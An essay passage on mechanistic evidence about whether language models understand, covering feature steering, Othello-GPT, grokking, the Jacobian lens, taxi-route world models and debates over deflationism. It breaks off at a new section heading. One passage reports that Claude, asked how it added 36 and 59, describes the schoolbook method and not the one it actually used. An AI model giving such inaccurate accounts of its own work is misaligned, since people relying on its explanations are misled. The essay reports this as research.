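Grammatical number is a fact about language, but the dispute is mostly about whether models understand the world. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz, the two philosophers behind the compression account, divide understanding into three tiers, each of which involves grasping connections. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear, as when a doctor recognises preeclampsia under several descriptions. State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts and follows them as they change, as when the doctor knows that this patient has preeclampsia and that her blood pressure is rising. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that accounts for them all. They argue that researchers have found mechanisms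 for all three in trained networks.

### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for both photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and the words "the colored bridge in SF". It also responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages. Other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activated it weakly at most, so it was not a feature for bridges or famous sights in general. The photographs and the phrase have almost nothing in common as inputs, but a model that treats them alike can better predict what people will write next.

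Such a feature is hard to find because single neurons rarely stand for one thing. A layer can store more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly. Templeton and colleagues separated the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the layer's activity using only a few items from a very long list. Researchers then name each item based on the inputs that activate it. However, Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method can produce interpretable results even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

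A fitting name is therefore not enough, and Templeton and colleagues also tested how the feature affected the model. When they held the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Without the change, it had said it was an AI with no physical form.

Researchers call this technique steering. The result shows that the feature influences the model's output, but such a large push reveals little about what the feature does at its normal strength. Suppressing the preeclampsia feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was more informative, because the new answer fitted the rival diagnosis.

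Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the bridge feature does much of what a concept does for a person. They also explain how a network could store facts about the bridge. Each layer has a part that works on one token at a time, and when the bridge's direction is active there, the weights can add activity along other directions. With made-up numbers, the result might be

0.9 × "San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss".

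This links the features themselves, not particular strings of words, so the model should be able to recall the fact however someone refers to the bridge. Experiments that interfere with these parts of the network support this account of where it recalls facts. But the links are fixed during training, so they aren't enough for a model to follow a situation that changes from one sentence to the next.

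### A board the model never saw

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc that was black when placed may be white now, so the list of moves does not directly show what is on the board.

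Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5". The training data did not include the rules or any depiction of the board. In one test they withheld from training every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of the possible games. The model still produced legal moves in those games, so it could not have been repeating games it had memorised.

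Li compares the model to a crow that sits outside a window while two friends call out their Othello moves. After many games, the crow starts calling out moves itself, and they are nearly always legal. The friends find two kinds of seed on its perch, laid out like the discs in their current game. They move some of the seeds, and the crow's next call is legal only in the new arrangement. After that, it is hard to deny that the crow uses the seeds to keep track of the game.

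The researchers used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the model. Linear probes were bad at identifying which squares were black and which were white. Two-layer probes did much better, with error rates as low as 1.7%, but a two-layer probe is itself a small neural network. As Beckmann and Queloz observe, a sceptic could still say that the probe had reconstructed a board that the model did not represent. Similarly, a powerful enough classifier might find the jet stream in the numbers of a climate model that has no variable for it.

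Nanda and colleagues answered this objection later in 2023 with linear probes that classified each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent). These probes identified the state of the whole board almost perfectly. Linear probes for colour had done much worse because the model predicts both players' moves, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Working out its colour means combining its owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do.

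Both teams then changed the model's internal encoding of the board. Suppose, for example, that white has discs on D5 and E4, black has discs on D4 and E5, and black is about to move. The legal moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4. If D5 were black, C5 and D6 would no longer trap anything, but F3 would become legal because it would trap the disc on E4. If experimenters change only the encoding of D5, a model that uses its internal board should therefore drop C5 and D6 and add F3. In the experiments, the altered models did choose moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one.

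That is much better evidence than a resemblance between the network and the board. Li and colleagues also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lay near each other, so a plot of them looked a little like a board. But they found a weaker version of the same pattern when they trained probes on random transformations of the moves, so some of the resemblance may come from the method. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that people can find matching structures almost anywhere, and that a match matters only if the system's success depends on it.

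On a minimal definition, Othello-GPT has a world model, since it represents the board in a way that preserves the relations between squares, and its legal moves depend on that representation. Some cognitive scientists also require a world model to let a system try out actions in advance, and nobody has shown that Othello-GPT does this. Later research suggests that it works out the board using many local rules rather than a single procedure. These points limit how much understanding of Othello we can attribute to the model, but the evidence still counts against the claim that it learned only which moves tend to follow which.

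### Adding on a clock

A network can also go from memorising answers to calculating them. One researcher discovered this by accident when he went on holiday and left a training run going. The network had learned its training examples long before and seemed to have stopped improving, but when he returned it was also solving examples it had never seen. Researchers call this sudden change "grokking", from Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding in one of his novels.

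In a separate study from 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a single-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so the count returns to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, so the answer is 126 − 113 = 13. The network soon got all of its training sums right but nearly all others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to almost 100%.

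It had learned to add by rotation. The method is easiest to follow on a clock, where each hour is 30°. Nine hours are 270° and five hours are 150°, so

270° + 150° = 420° = 360° + 60°.

The full turn doesn't change where the hand ends up, so it points to 60°, which is 2 o'clock, without a separate step to subtract 12.

The network's circle has 113 steps instead of 12. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the hand goes round as a runs from 0 to 113. To combine two numbers it uses the identities

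cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb).

For the clock, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network then turns the angle back into a number by giving every possible answer c a score of cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. A faster circle separates neighbours but does not separate some other numbers. At k = 28, an answer that is wrong by one scores only 0.01, but one that is wrong by four scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different values of k, because only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

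Nanda and colleagues also disabled parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the rotation circuit had begun to form well before results on new sums improved. At first the circuit worked alongside the memorised answers. Training penalised large weights, so memorising thousands of separate sums incurred a large penalty, and the network gradually lost the memorised answers. As it did, its performance on new sums jumped. Networks trained without some pressure towards simplicity didn't grok at all.

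For Beckmann and Queloz, this is principled understanding. The complete table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums, and the network replaced the ones it had memorised with a single method that also gives the rest. This clearly meets the standards set by Choi's measure and the compression account. But any understanding the network has is narrow. It can't explain what addition is, use it to count apples, or switch to a clock with 114 steps. Beckmann and Queloz call such understanding "crystallized", because training fixes the method and the network can't adapt it to a new kind of problem.

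### Two steps in one answer

Othello-GPT and the adding network are tiny, and each had to learn a closed domain with exact rules, which medicine lacks. Beckmann and Queloz themselves compare Othello-GPT to the fruit flies used in genetics research. Such experiments show that learning to predict tokens can produce an internal model, but they give little reason to think that a commercial chatbot has one for any particular subject.

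The features in Claude are better evidence on this point. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers published several studies tracing circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out a computation. In one of these studies, the case of the pregnant woman, the model seemed to take two steps, from the symptoms to preeclampsia and from preeclampsia to a further symptom. The model used another circuit to plan the structure of a poem. These studies covered single prompts, so they don't show how common such steps are.

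In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested many more prompts on newer models, chiefly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words, including those it never writes. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t),

where h_(ℓ, t) is the activity at layer ℓ for the token in position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the activity now would alter the last layer now or later, and the average covers a thousand pieces of text. Applying J_ℓ to the activity, followed by the model's own final step, gives a ranked list of the words that this activity tends to make the model say. They call the method the Jacobian lens.

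One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept for a random alternative produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

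The model seems to identify the animal first and only then compute the number of legs. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animal worked earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% in the median case. If the direction for "ant" simply contained a little of the direction for "6", so that swapping the animal supplied the answer without a second step, both swaps should work at the same depth.

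Opus 4.5 showed a longer chain when it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. The lens ranked 21 highest, then 42 some layers later, and finally 49.

The planned rhymes are harder to reconcile with the idea that a model looks only one word ahead. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 continued, "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" there, the line ended in "morning light". The model still produces one token at a time, but it had changed "coming" to "morning" before it reached the rhyme, so the planned word influenced the words leading up to it.

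The same paper gives some support to the sceptic's point about how easily a probe can find information. Gurnee and colleagues built ordinary probe directions for the intermediate concepts in 90 two-step questions, then split each direction into a part that the lens picks out and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the lens part from changing as a result. So most of what a probe could read about a concept such as "spider" did little to produce the answer.

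Even when information appears in the lens, the model may not use it. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. If the researchers replaced it with "French", the model named French as the language of the passage and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently had another way to keep writing in Spanish that didn't depend on being able to name the language.

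These results answer much of the complaint about toy models, but three swaps in ten failed even on simple questions with a known intermediate step, and the lens finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token. Anthropic was also studying its own products, so independent checks matter. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer for programmers, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

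### Access to information and experience

Gurnee and colleagues relate their findings to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. A person reading this sentence can report what it means and reason about it, but she can't report how her brain controls her posture. Philosophers use the term "access consciousness" for information being available to report and reason with. According to global workspace theory, information becomes available in this way when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once.

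The concepts in the lens have some of the same properties. The model can report them, use them for many purposes and, to some extent, call them up on request. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens, although the model wrote only the sentence. When they suppressed the strongest concepts in the lens, the model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed at nearly all of the two-step questions. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell less if it could write out its steps, perhaps because the written steps stored information it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

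None of this shows that the model experiences anything. Gurnee and colleagues explicitly take no position on how access relates to subjective experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, introduces the research with the phrase "consciously accessible", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a claim that the model has subjective experiences.

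Asked to describe its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally uses the language of sensation and feeling. When the researchers suppressed the strongest concepts in the lens, it still wrote fluently about its own processing, but in a detached and mechanical tone. The same thing happened when it described how a person feels on opening a letter from someone she hasn't heard from in years. The suppressed concepts seem to help the model write about anyone's experience, so the change in tone doesn't show that its descriptions of itself had reported something real.

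*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects replies from outside experts whom Anthropic invited to respond. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, believe that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace. They therefore think the findings bear on whether Claude is conscious, and they see many of the ingredients of consciousness in it. They also list differences from people, such as the lack of a body and of lasting memories of past events. In another reply, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that interpretability research has yet found in language models, but they remain very uncertain whether the models have experiences.

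The disagreement is about global workspace theory, not the measurements. Even someone who rejects the theory can't easily deny that Claude works out an unstated fact and uses it to reach another. People who tie understanding to abilities were asking, in part, whether models can do this.

### Simulating a system and understanding it

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, object that a system could have a world model and still not understand the world. They use "world model" to mean an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which these states change. They argue, with three examples, that human understanding doesn't consist in this kind of tracking. They don't claim that AI can't understand anything.

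Douglas Hofstadter imagines a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. Someone enters a number by setting up that many dominoes in a row and knocking over the first. The falling dominoes then test the number for divisors, and a particular stretch falls only if they find one. With 641 dominoes, that stretch never falls because 641 is prime. No domino has that fact as its state. A system that tracks every domino can instead attribute the result to the neighbouring domino not falling, and repeat that answer for each domino back to the start.

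A richer world model could include "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi object that if anything can count as a state, the claim that a system has a world model explains less and becomes harder to refute. But researchers couldn't add such states at will, because the tests for representation apply to abstract properties too. An experimenter could look for a state that distinguishes primes from other numbers, switch it, and see whether the model changes its prediction about which dominoes will fall. If the prediction stayed the same, the claim that the model uses such a state would fail. The compression account already explains why knowing about primes is better than tracking dominoes, since one short fact predicts what would otherwise take thousands of steps to simulate.

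Their second example is mathematical proof. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who check every step of a proof don't feel they understand it until they see why the steps come in that order. Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (for example, 13 = 4 + 9). Many mathematicians can easily verify it but struggle to understand it. They can't say which step contains the main idea or why anyone would have thought of it. A model that only followed the steps would understand the proof no better than they do.

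This is a good objection to anyone who treats Othello-GPT's internal model of the board as proof of general understanding. Knowing which moves are legal differs from playing Othello well, roughly as checking a proof differs from finding one. The planned rhyme is a small counterexample to the idea that language models never get beyond this stage, because the model chose earlier words to set up a later one. But planning a rhyme a few words ahead is a modest achievement, and nobody has shown by similar methods that a model grasps the plan of a long proof.

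The third example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons can move only in certain orbits and give off light when they jump from an outer orbit to an inner one. A student might picture this correctly and still wonder why anyone would believe it. Karl Popper thought she would not understand the theory until she knew the problem Bohr was trying to solve, which was that atoms give off light only at certain frequencies and older physics could not explain why.

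A language model may have an advantage here over a system that only simulates electrons, because its training data include histories of physics that describe Bohr's problem. But it could also have just learned to repeat what those books say. To test whether it understands the explanation, researchers would have to find the model's internal state for "why Bohr needed the jumps", change it, and check that the right conclusions change with it, as Gurnee and colleagues did for "spider". Researchers have done this for animals, countries and rhymes, but not yet for an explanation as complicated as Bohr's.

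## When sound procedures and heuristics share one model

Othello-GPT represents the whole board, but it seems to work out the board from many local rules. One such rule might be that if black has just played C5 and has a disc on E5, any disc on D5 is now black. This rule is correct but covers only one short line, so the network needs a great many like it, and it may go wrong in a position that none of them fits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study that describes what the network learned as a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model.

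They also took networks that could predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same moves as the real ones. The networks had apparently used the information they needed to predict the next move, but not the rest. This is consistent with the finding that probes can read the board almost perfectly from Othello-GPT, since a network may contain information that it doesn't use when it learns a new task.

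### A good route and a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on lists of directions between pairs of Manhattan's 4,580 intersections, some taken from records of real taxi rides. Each list gave a start, a destination and then the turns, such as "N, NW, E". One model learned from shortest routes and another from random ones. Given a new start and destination, the first model produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

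Nearly all of the turns these models chose were legal, but that is a weak test. In a game of Connect Four played on a board with 1,000 rows until every column is full, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination have the same legal continuations, so they tested whether the models treated such pairs alike. A perfect map would score 1. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the model trained on random routes scored 0.50.

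The researchers also tried to draw the street map that the second model's routes implied. Some streets on it were labelled northwest but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the first model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The model trained on random routes did much better, but still produced valid routes only about half the time when three quarters of its turns were detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true street map.

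But a driver with a perfect map can also get lost if she is wrong about which corner she is on. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the model trained on random routes and found a faithful map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the position the model had encoded, it chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of trials, compared with 8% when they substituted a random intersection. The model also had a separate "goal compass" that encoded the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

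Most of the errors came from how the model tracked its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions of its activity, so the signal for one intersection partly activates others. When a trip has taken many turns and the destination is still far off, the signal for the true position weakens, and a wrong intersection can become the most active. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. The mistake is often harmless because intersections with the same legal turns lie close together in the model's activity, and a turn chosen for the wrong one is then also legal at the right one.

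When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of routes without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. So mistakes about position explain some of the failures on detours, though more than a quarter of those trips still failed. In the model trained on shortest routes, however, the same method could identify only 12.7% of intersections to the same standard. That model found the best routes but had a less faithful map than the other model, which wandered because it was trained on wandering routes.

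### Orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has made the same step. They trained one on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. Then they trained it further on examples of the force and used software to find the formula that best matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When they gave the same task to a model that received the true masses and positions, the software recovered Newton's law.

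Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. The earlier study had split each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training the network could not tell that neighbouring positions were close together. It never fully learned this, and without accurate distances it could hardly find a law that depends on them. Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates and added a little noise to its training data, so that it learned to recover from its own errors.

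What it learned then depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly. With only two, a probe could read the force almost perfectly instead. The reason is fairly simple. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)(Δt)²,

where a is the planet's acceleration, which is proportional to the force on it. A network that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse to them, so it needs something close to a to predict well.

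This shows that transformers can learn to encode the force, but it is not quite a rediscovery of Newton's law. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew the form of the law, and the pull of the sun was the same in all their data, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. They also used only probes, so they didn't show that the network uses the information. The network that saw 100 positions predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors. Training for prediction alone would therefore favour Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force law here.

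### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude adds two-digit numbers. Queloz and Beckmann describe the results for 36 + 59. One path through the network uses stored associations between sums and answers to estimate that the total is around 92. Another uses only the final digits to determine that the answer ends in 5, since 6 + 9 = 15. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer.

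Neither path could find the answer alone, because the estimate is off by 3 and a tenth of all whole numbers share the final digit. Together they give the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5, so an estimate of 89 would have led to 85 instead.

When someone asks Claude how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method is correct, but Claude used a different one. It presumably learned the explanation from text in which people explain addition, and learned to add by predicting the answers to sums. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method it used.

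Other models contain more general procedures. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, uses one group of 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes eight months after June, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. But a sound procedure doesn't always determine a model's answer. In 2025 Kim and colleagues found a circuit in language models that judges syllogisms (arguments from two premises to a conclusion) by their logical form. For example, "All apples are vegetations" and "All vegetations are institutions" together imply that some apples are institutions, provided that apples exist. The models are less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one that apples are fruits, because other mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are believable can outweigh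 the logic circuit.

People show the same content effect, but in the models researchers can see that the correct procedure was present and that a heuristic overrode it. Rai and colleagues found something similar in models balancing brackets. When the researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%.

### An account that allows for many mechanisms

Queloz and Beckmann call such systems "polyphonic", meaning many-voiced. They compare a language model to a jury with a new panel every day. Each panel corresponds to a layer of the model. It reads the notes earlier panels left, which correspond to the model's active features, and adds its own. Some jurors reason carefully and others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody presides, but the jury has to return one verdict at the end.

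Their definition of understanding relies on "sound circuitry", a set of features, connections and circuits whose states match the things and dependencies that matter for a task. The circuitry uses that match to produce answers that would be reliably correct if nothing interfered. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its answer comes from such circuitry. The model must contain the circuitry, the case must activate it, the model must apply it correctly, and the circuitry must control the output. The taxi model failed to apply its map correctly, and in the models that rejected the argument about apples, the sound circuitry did not control the output.

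Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which grows with the accuracy and generality of its circuitry, from how strongly that circuitry controls the model's behavior. A model whose understanding is deep but only weakly controls its behavior may make as many mistakes as one that always applies a few shallow rules. The first model needs better coordination, while the second needs to learn more.

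The account also allows heuristics to contribute to understanding. Claude's rough estimate and its rule about final digits are both heuristics, but their combination can be sound. Finding a heuristic at work therefore doesn't show that the model lacks understanding. Finding that a known sound circuit is inactive doesn't show it either, because a different circuit may be doing the task. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a set of connections sufficient for a task and found many different sets with little overlap.

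A teacher who hears a student explain a method reasonably expects her to be able to apply it, predict its results and spot errors in it. This inference is less reliable for a language model, because separate circuits may support each of these abilities. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem whose first line ended in "out" with a third line ending in "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it said that they don't.

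Good results can also mislead. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to judge reliably whether film reviews were favourable. But it relied partly on the names of actors who happened to appear in favourable or unfavourable reviews, and changing a name often reversed its judgement.

A sceptic could object that this account can excuse any failure, because one can always say that the sound circuitry was there but something stopped it from working. Experiments have tested and supported that claim for the taxi model and the brackets, but it isn't yet testable for the rhyme. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that GPT-4o may have polyphonic understanding of rhyme schemes rather than none, but they admit that one can't tell from its answers alone whether the right circuitry was missing, inactive or overruled.

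### Whether the word can be avoided

A deflationist could accept these findings and still refuse to call them understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply with what they call the reintroduction argument. Suppose the doctor who receives a surprising diagnosis from a model wants to decide whether to trust it without asking what the model understands. A benchmark score isn't enough, so she might look at the model's record with similar patients. But which patients are similar depends on what disease this one has, which is what she wanted the model to tell her.

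She therefore has to ask how the model reached its answer. She could ask whether the diagnosis would change if the causes of the illness were different, whether it would stay the same if the case were reworded, whether it fits the model's other statements about the disease, or whether the model has reduced its cases to a general rule. Philosophers have proposed each of these as a mark of understanding, so Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she is using the concept of understanding again, even if she calls it something else.

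The deflationist's best answer is probably that people ask similar questions about instruments. A hospital wants to know whether a blood test responds to a disease or to something that often accompanies it, and whether it works on patients unlike those in the trial, but nobody infers that a good blood test understands anything. Queloz and Beckmann also define sound circuitry without mental vocabulary, so the doctor could ask whether the model has such circuitry.

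They would reply that the debate over AI understanding is about the inferences people draw from the word, and that "sound circuitry" supports the important ones. But they want to give up some of those inferences, such as the inference that a system that can explain something can also do it. A doctor who hears that a model understands preeclampsia is likely to draw that inference, so the deflationist has a practical reason to avoid the word.

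In Queloz and Beckmann's favour, a blood test answers one fixed question, while the doctor may bring the model a case nobody foresaw, and people ordinarily speak of understanding when they trust someone with such cases. The argument doesn't oblige deflationists to say that models understand. But those who compare models to instruments have conceded that some models track the structure of a disease and others don't, and that someone has to examine the models to find out which do.

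### Fractured understanding

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the philosopher David Freeborn starts from two opposite reactions to these systems. One is to wonder how they could do so much without understanding, and the other is to wonder how they could fail so badly if they had any. He proposes that a system understands a property of something if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is connected to the thing by stable rules, and supports reliable predictions. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. He argues that neural networks often have it, but in a "fractured" form. Their internal variables don't line up with the natural variables of the domain, and their competence is spread over fragments that each work locally instead of following from a few principles.

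Part of his case concerns how common networks are built. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces,

f(x) = A_k x + b_k for x in region k,

where A_k and b_k are numbers fixed by its weights. Suppose that a network approximates x² by one straight line from 0 to 1 and another, 3x − 2, from 1 to 2. At 1.5 it gives 2.5, which is close to the correct 2.25. If no further piece begins after 2, it gives 28 at 10, where the correct answer is 100. Real networks have vastly more pieces, but Freeborn thinks that they too tend to be reliable in places without being general.

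The five laws of gravity fit this description well, but Claude's addition fits it less well because its two paths succeed by working together. Queloz and Beckmann object that "fractured" suggests the loss of an earlier unity, whereas having several mechanisms can make a system more accurate or let it keep working when one fails. The two accounts are compatible, since a network might have fragmentary knowledge of physics and well-coordinated knowledge of arithmetic. But Freeborn deliberately leaves language models for later. He thinks one must first ask whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world.

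### People and the largest models

Human minds also contain many mechanisms. Different parts of the brain can perform the same function, and psychologists have long distinguished fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. People who feel sure they understand a familiar device often discover, when asked to explain it, that they know only fragments. Queloz and Beckmann accept all this but think people are better than models at assembling the fragments, partly because people can check their work, use pen and paper, and correct one another.

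That makes the difference one of degree, and some evidence suggests that training can reduce it. Venhoff and colleagues found that a reasoning model's chain of thought uses a few kinds of step, such as planning, checking and going back, and that the base model could already perform them. They trained a simple program to choose the next kind of step and steer the base model towards it, which closed most of the gap between the two models. Still, nobody has measured coordination in people and models on the same scale, so the claim that people are better at it rests mainly on models' strange errors.

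Most of the evidence about mixed mechanisms comes from small or old models: GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, an early Claude and networks trained only on taxi routes. Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that frontier models, the most capable of their time, are too complex for anyone to reverse-engineer in full. They argue that larger models should be able to learn what small ones can, and that they tend to generalise better. That makes sound circuitry likely in frontier models but doesn't show how often it controls their answers. The swaps of "spider" and "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 show an intermediate concept controlling an answer, but only for short questions. Queloz and Beckmann cite no study that checks all of their conditions in a frontier model on a task such as diagnosis.

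Tests of behaviour are easier to run on such models but harder to interpret. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle whose clues settled who sat where. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. The taxi model trained on random routes also scored low on this kind of test, even though it contained a faithful map, so GPT-4's score doesn't show whether it lacked a representation of the seating or had one and failed to use it.

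## What systems have achieved and how the claims are inflated

Almost every test described so far had an answer that its designers already knew, so a sceptic could suspect that a model had simply recalled it. In 2026 language models began to answer mathematical questions that nobody had been able to answer. People who think that models understand draw an argument from this:

1. A model has solved a problem that nobody had solved before.
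2. Its training data therefore did not contain the solution, so the model cannot have recalled it.
3. A system that solves hard problems without recalling their solutions understands something about them.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding solutions that other people had published and Bloom had missed.

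People who think understanding is an ability will readily accept the third premise, but those who think it requires a conscious grasp of meaning will not.

### From "sparks" to general intelligence

Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft made an early version of the argument in their 2023 "Sparks" paper. Before GPT-4's release, they tested an early version on problems they had invented, including the one about stacking nine eggs and a laptop, hoping its training data contained nothing similar. Outsiders couldn't check this because OpenAI had not disclosed the data. When Emily Bender debated Bubeck in March 2025, she said that the claim that models understand needs extraordinary evidence, and that nobody should hide data that would help verify it, according to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). Bubeck, who had moved to OpenAI, thought one could judge a system's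 understanding only by talking to it and probing the depth of that understanding, not by relying on benchmarks.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a stronger version of the claim in *Nature* in February 2026, answering yes to their title question, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent. Their evidence, as excerpted in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, includes gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems that models helped mathematicians prove, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. They also accuse some sceptics of dogmatism for always predicting failure just beyond what models have achieved.

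The accusation is unfair to sceptics who said in advance what would change their minds. *Turing cycles* (2026) raises another objection, that the comment shifts from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The terms are nearly the same, but companies often use the second for a system that could do most paid work better than people can. A reader who accepts that a model handles many kinds of task might come away believing the much larger claim that it can outperform people at most paid work.

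Knowing how engineers trained a network doesn't tell anyone how it reaches an answer. This makes another possible objection weaker, that Chen and colleagues treat both people and models as black boxes and compare their outputs, even though engineers built the models and know how they work.

### Reading a mind into text

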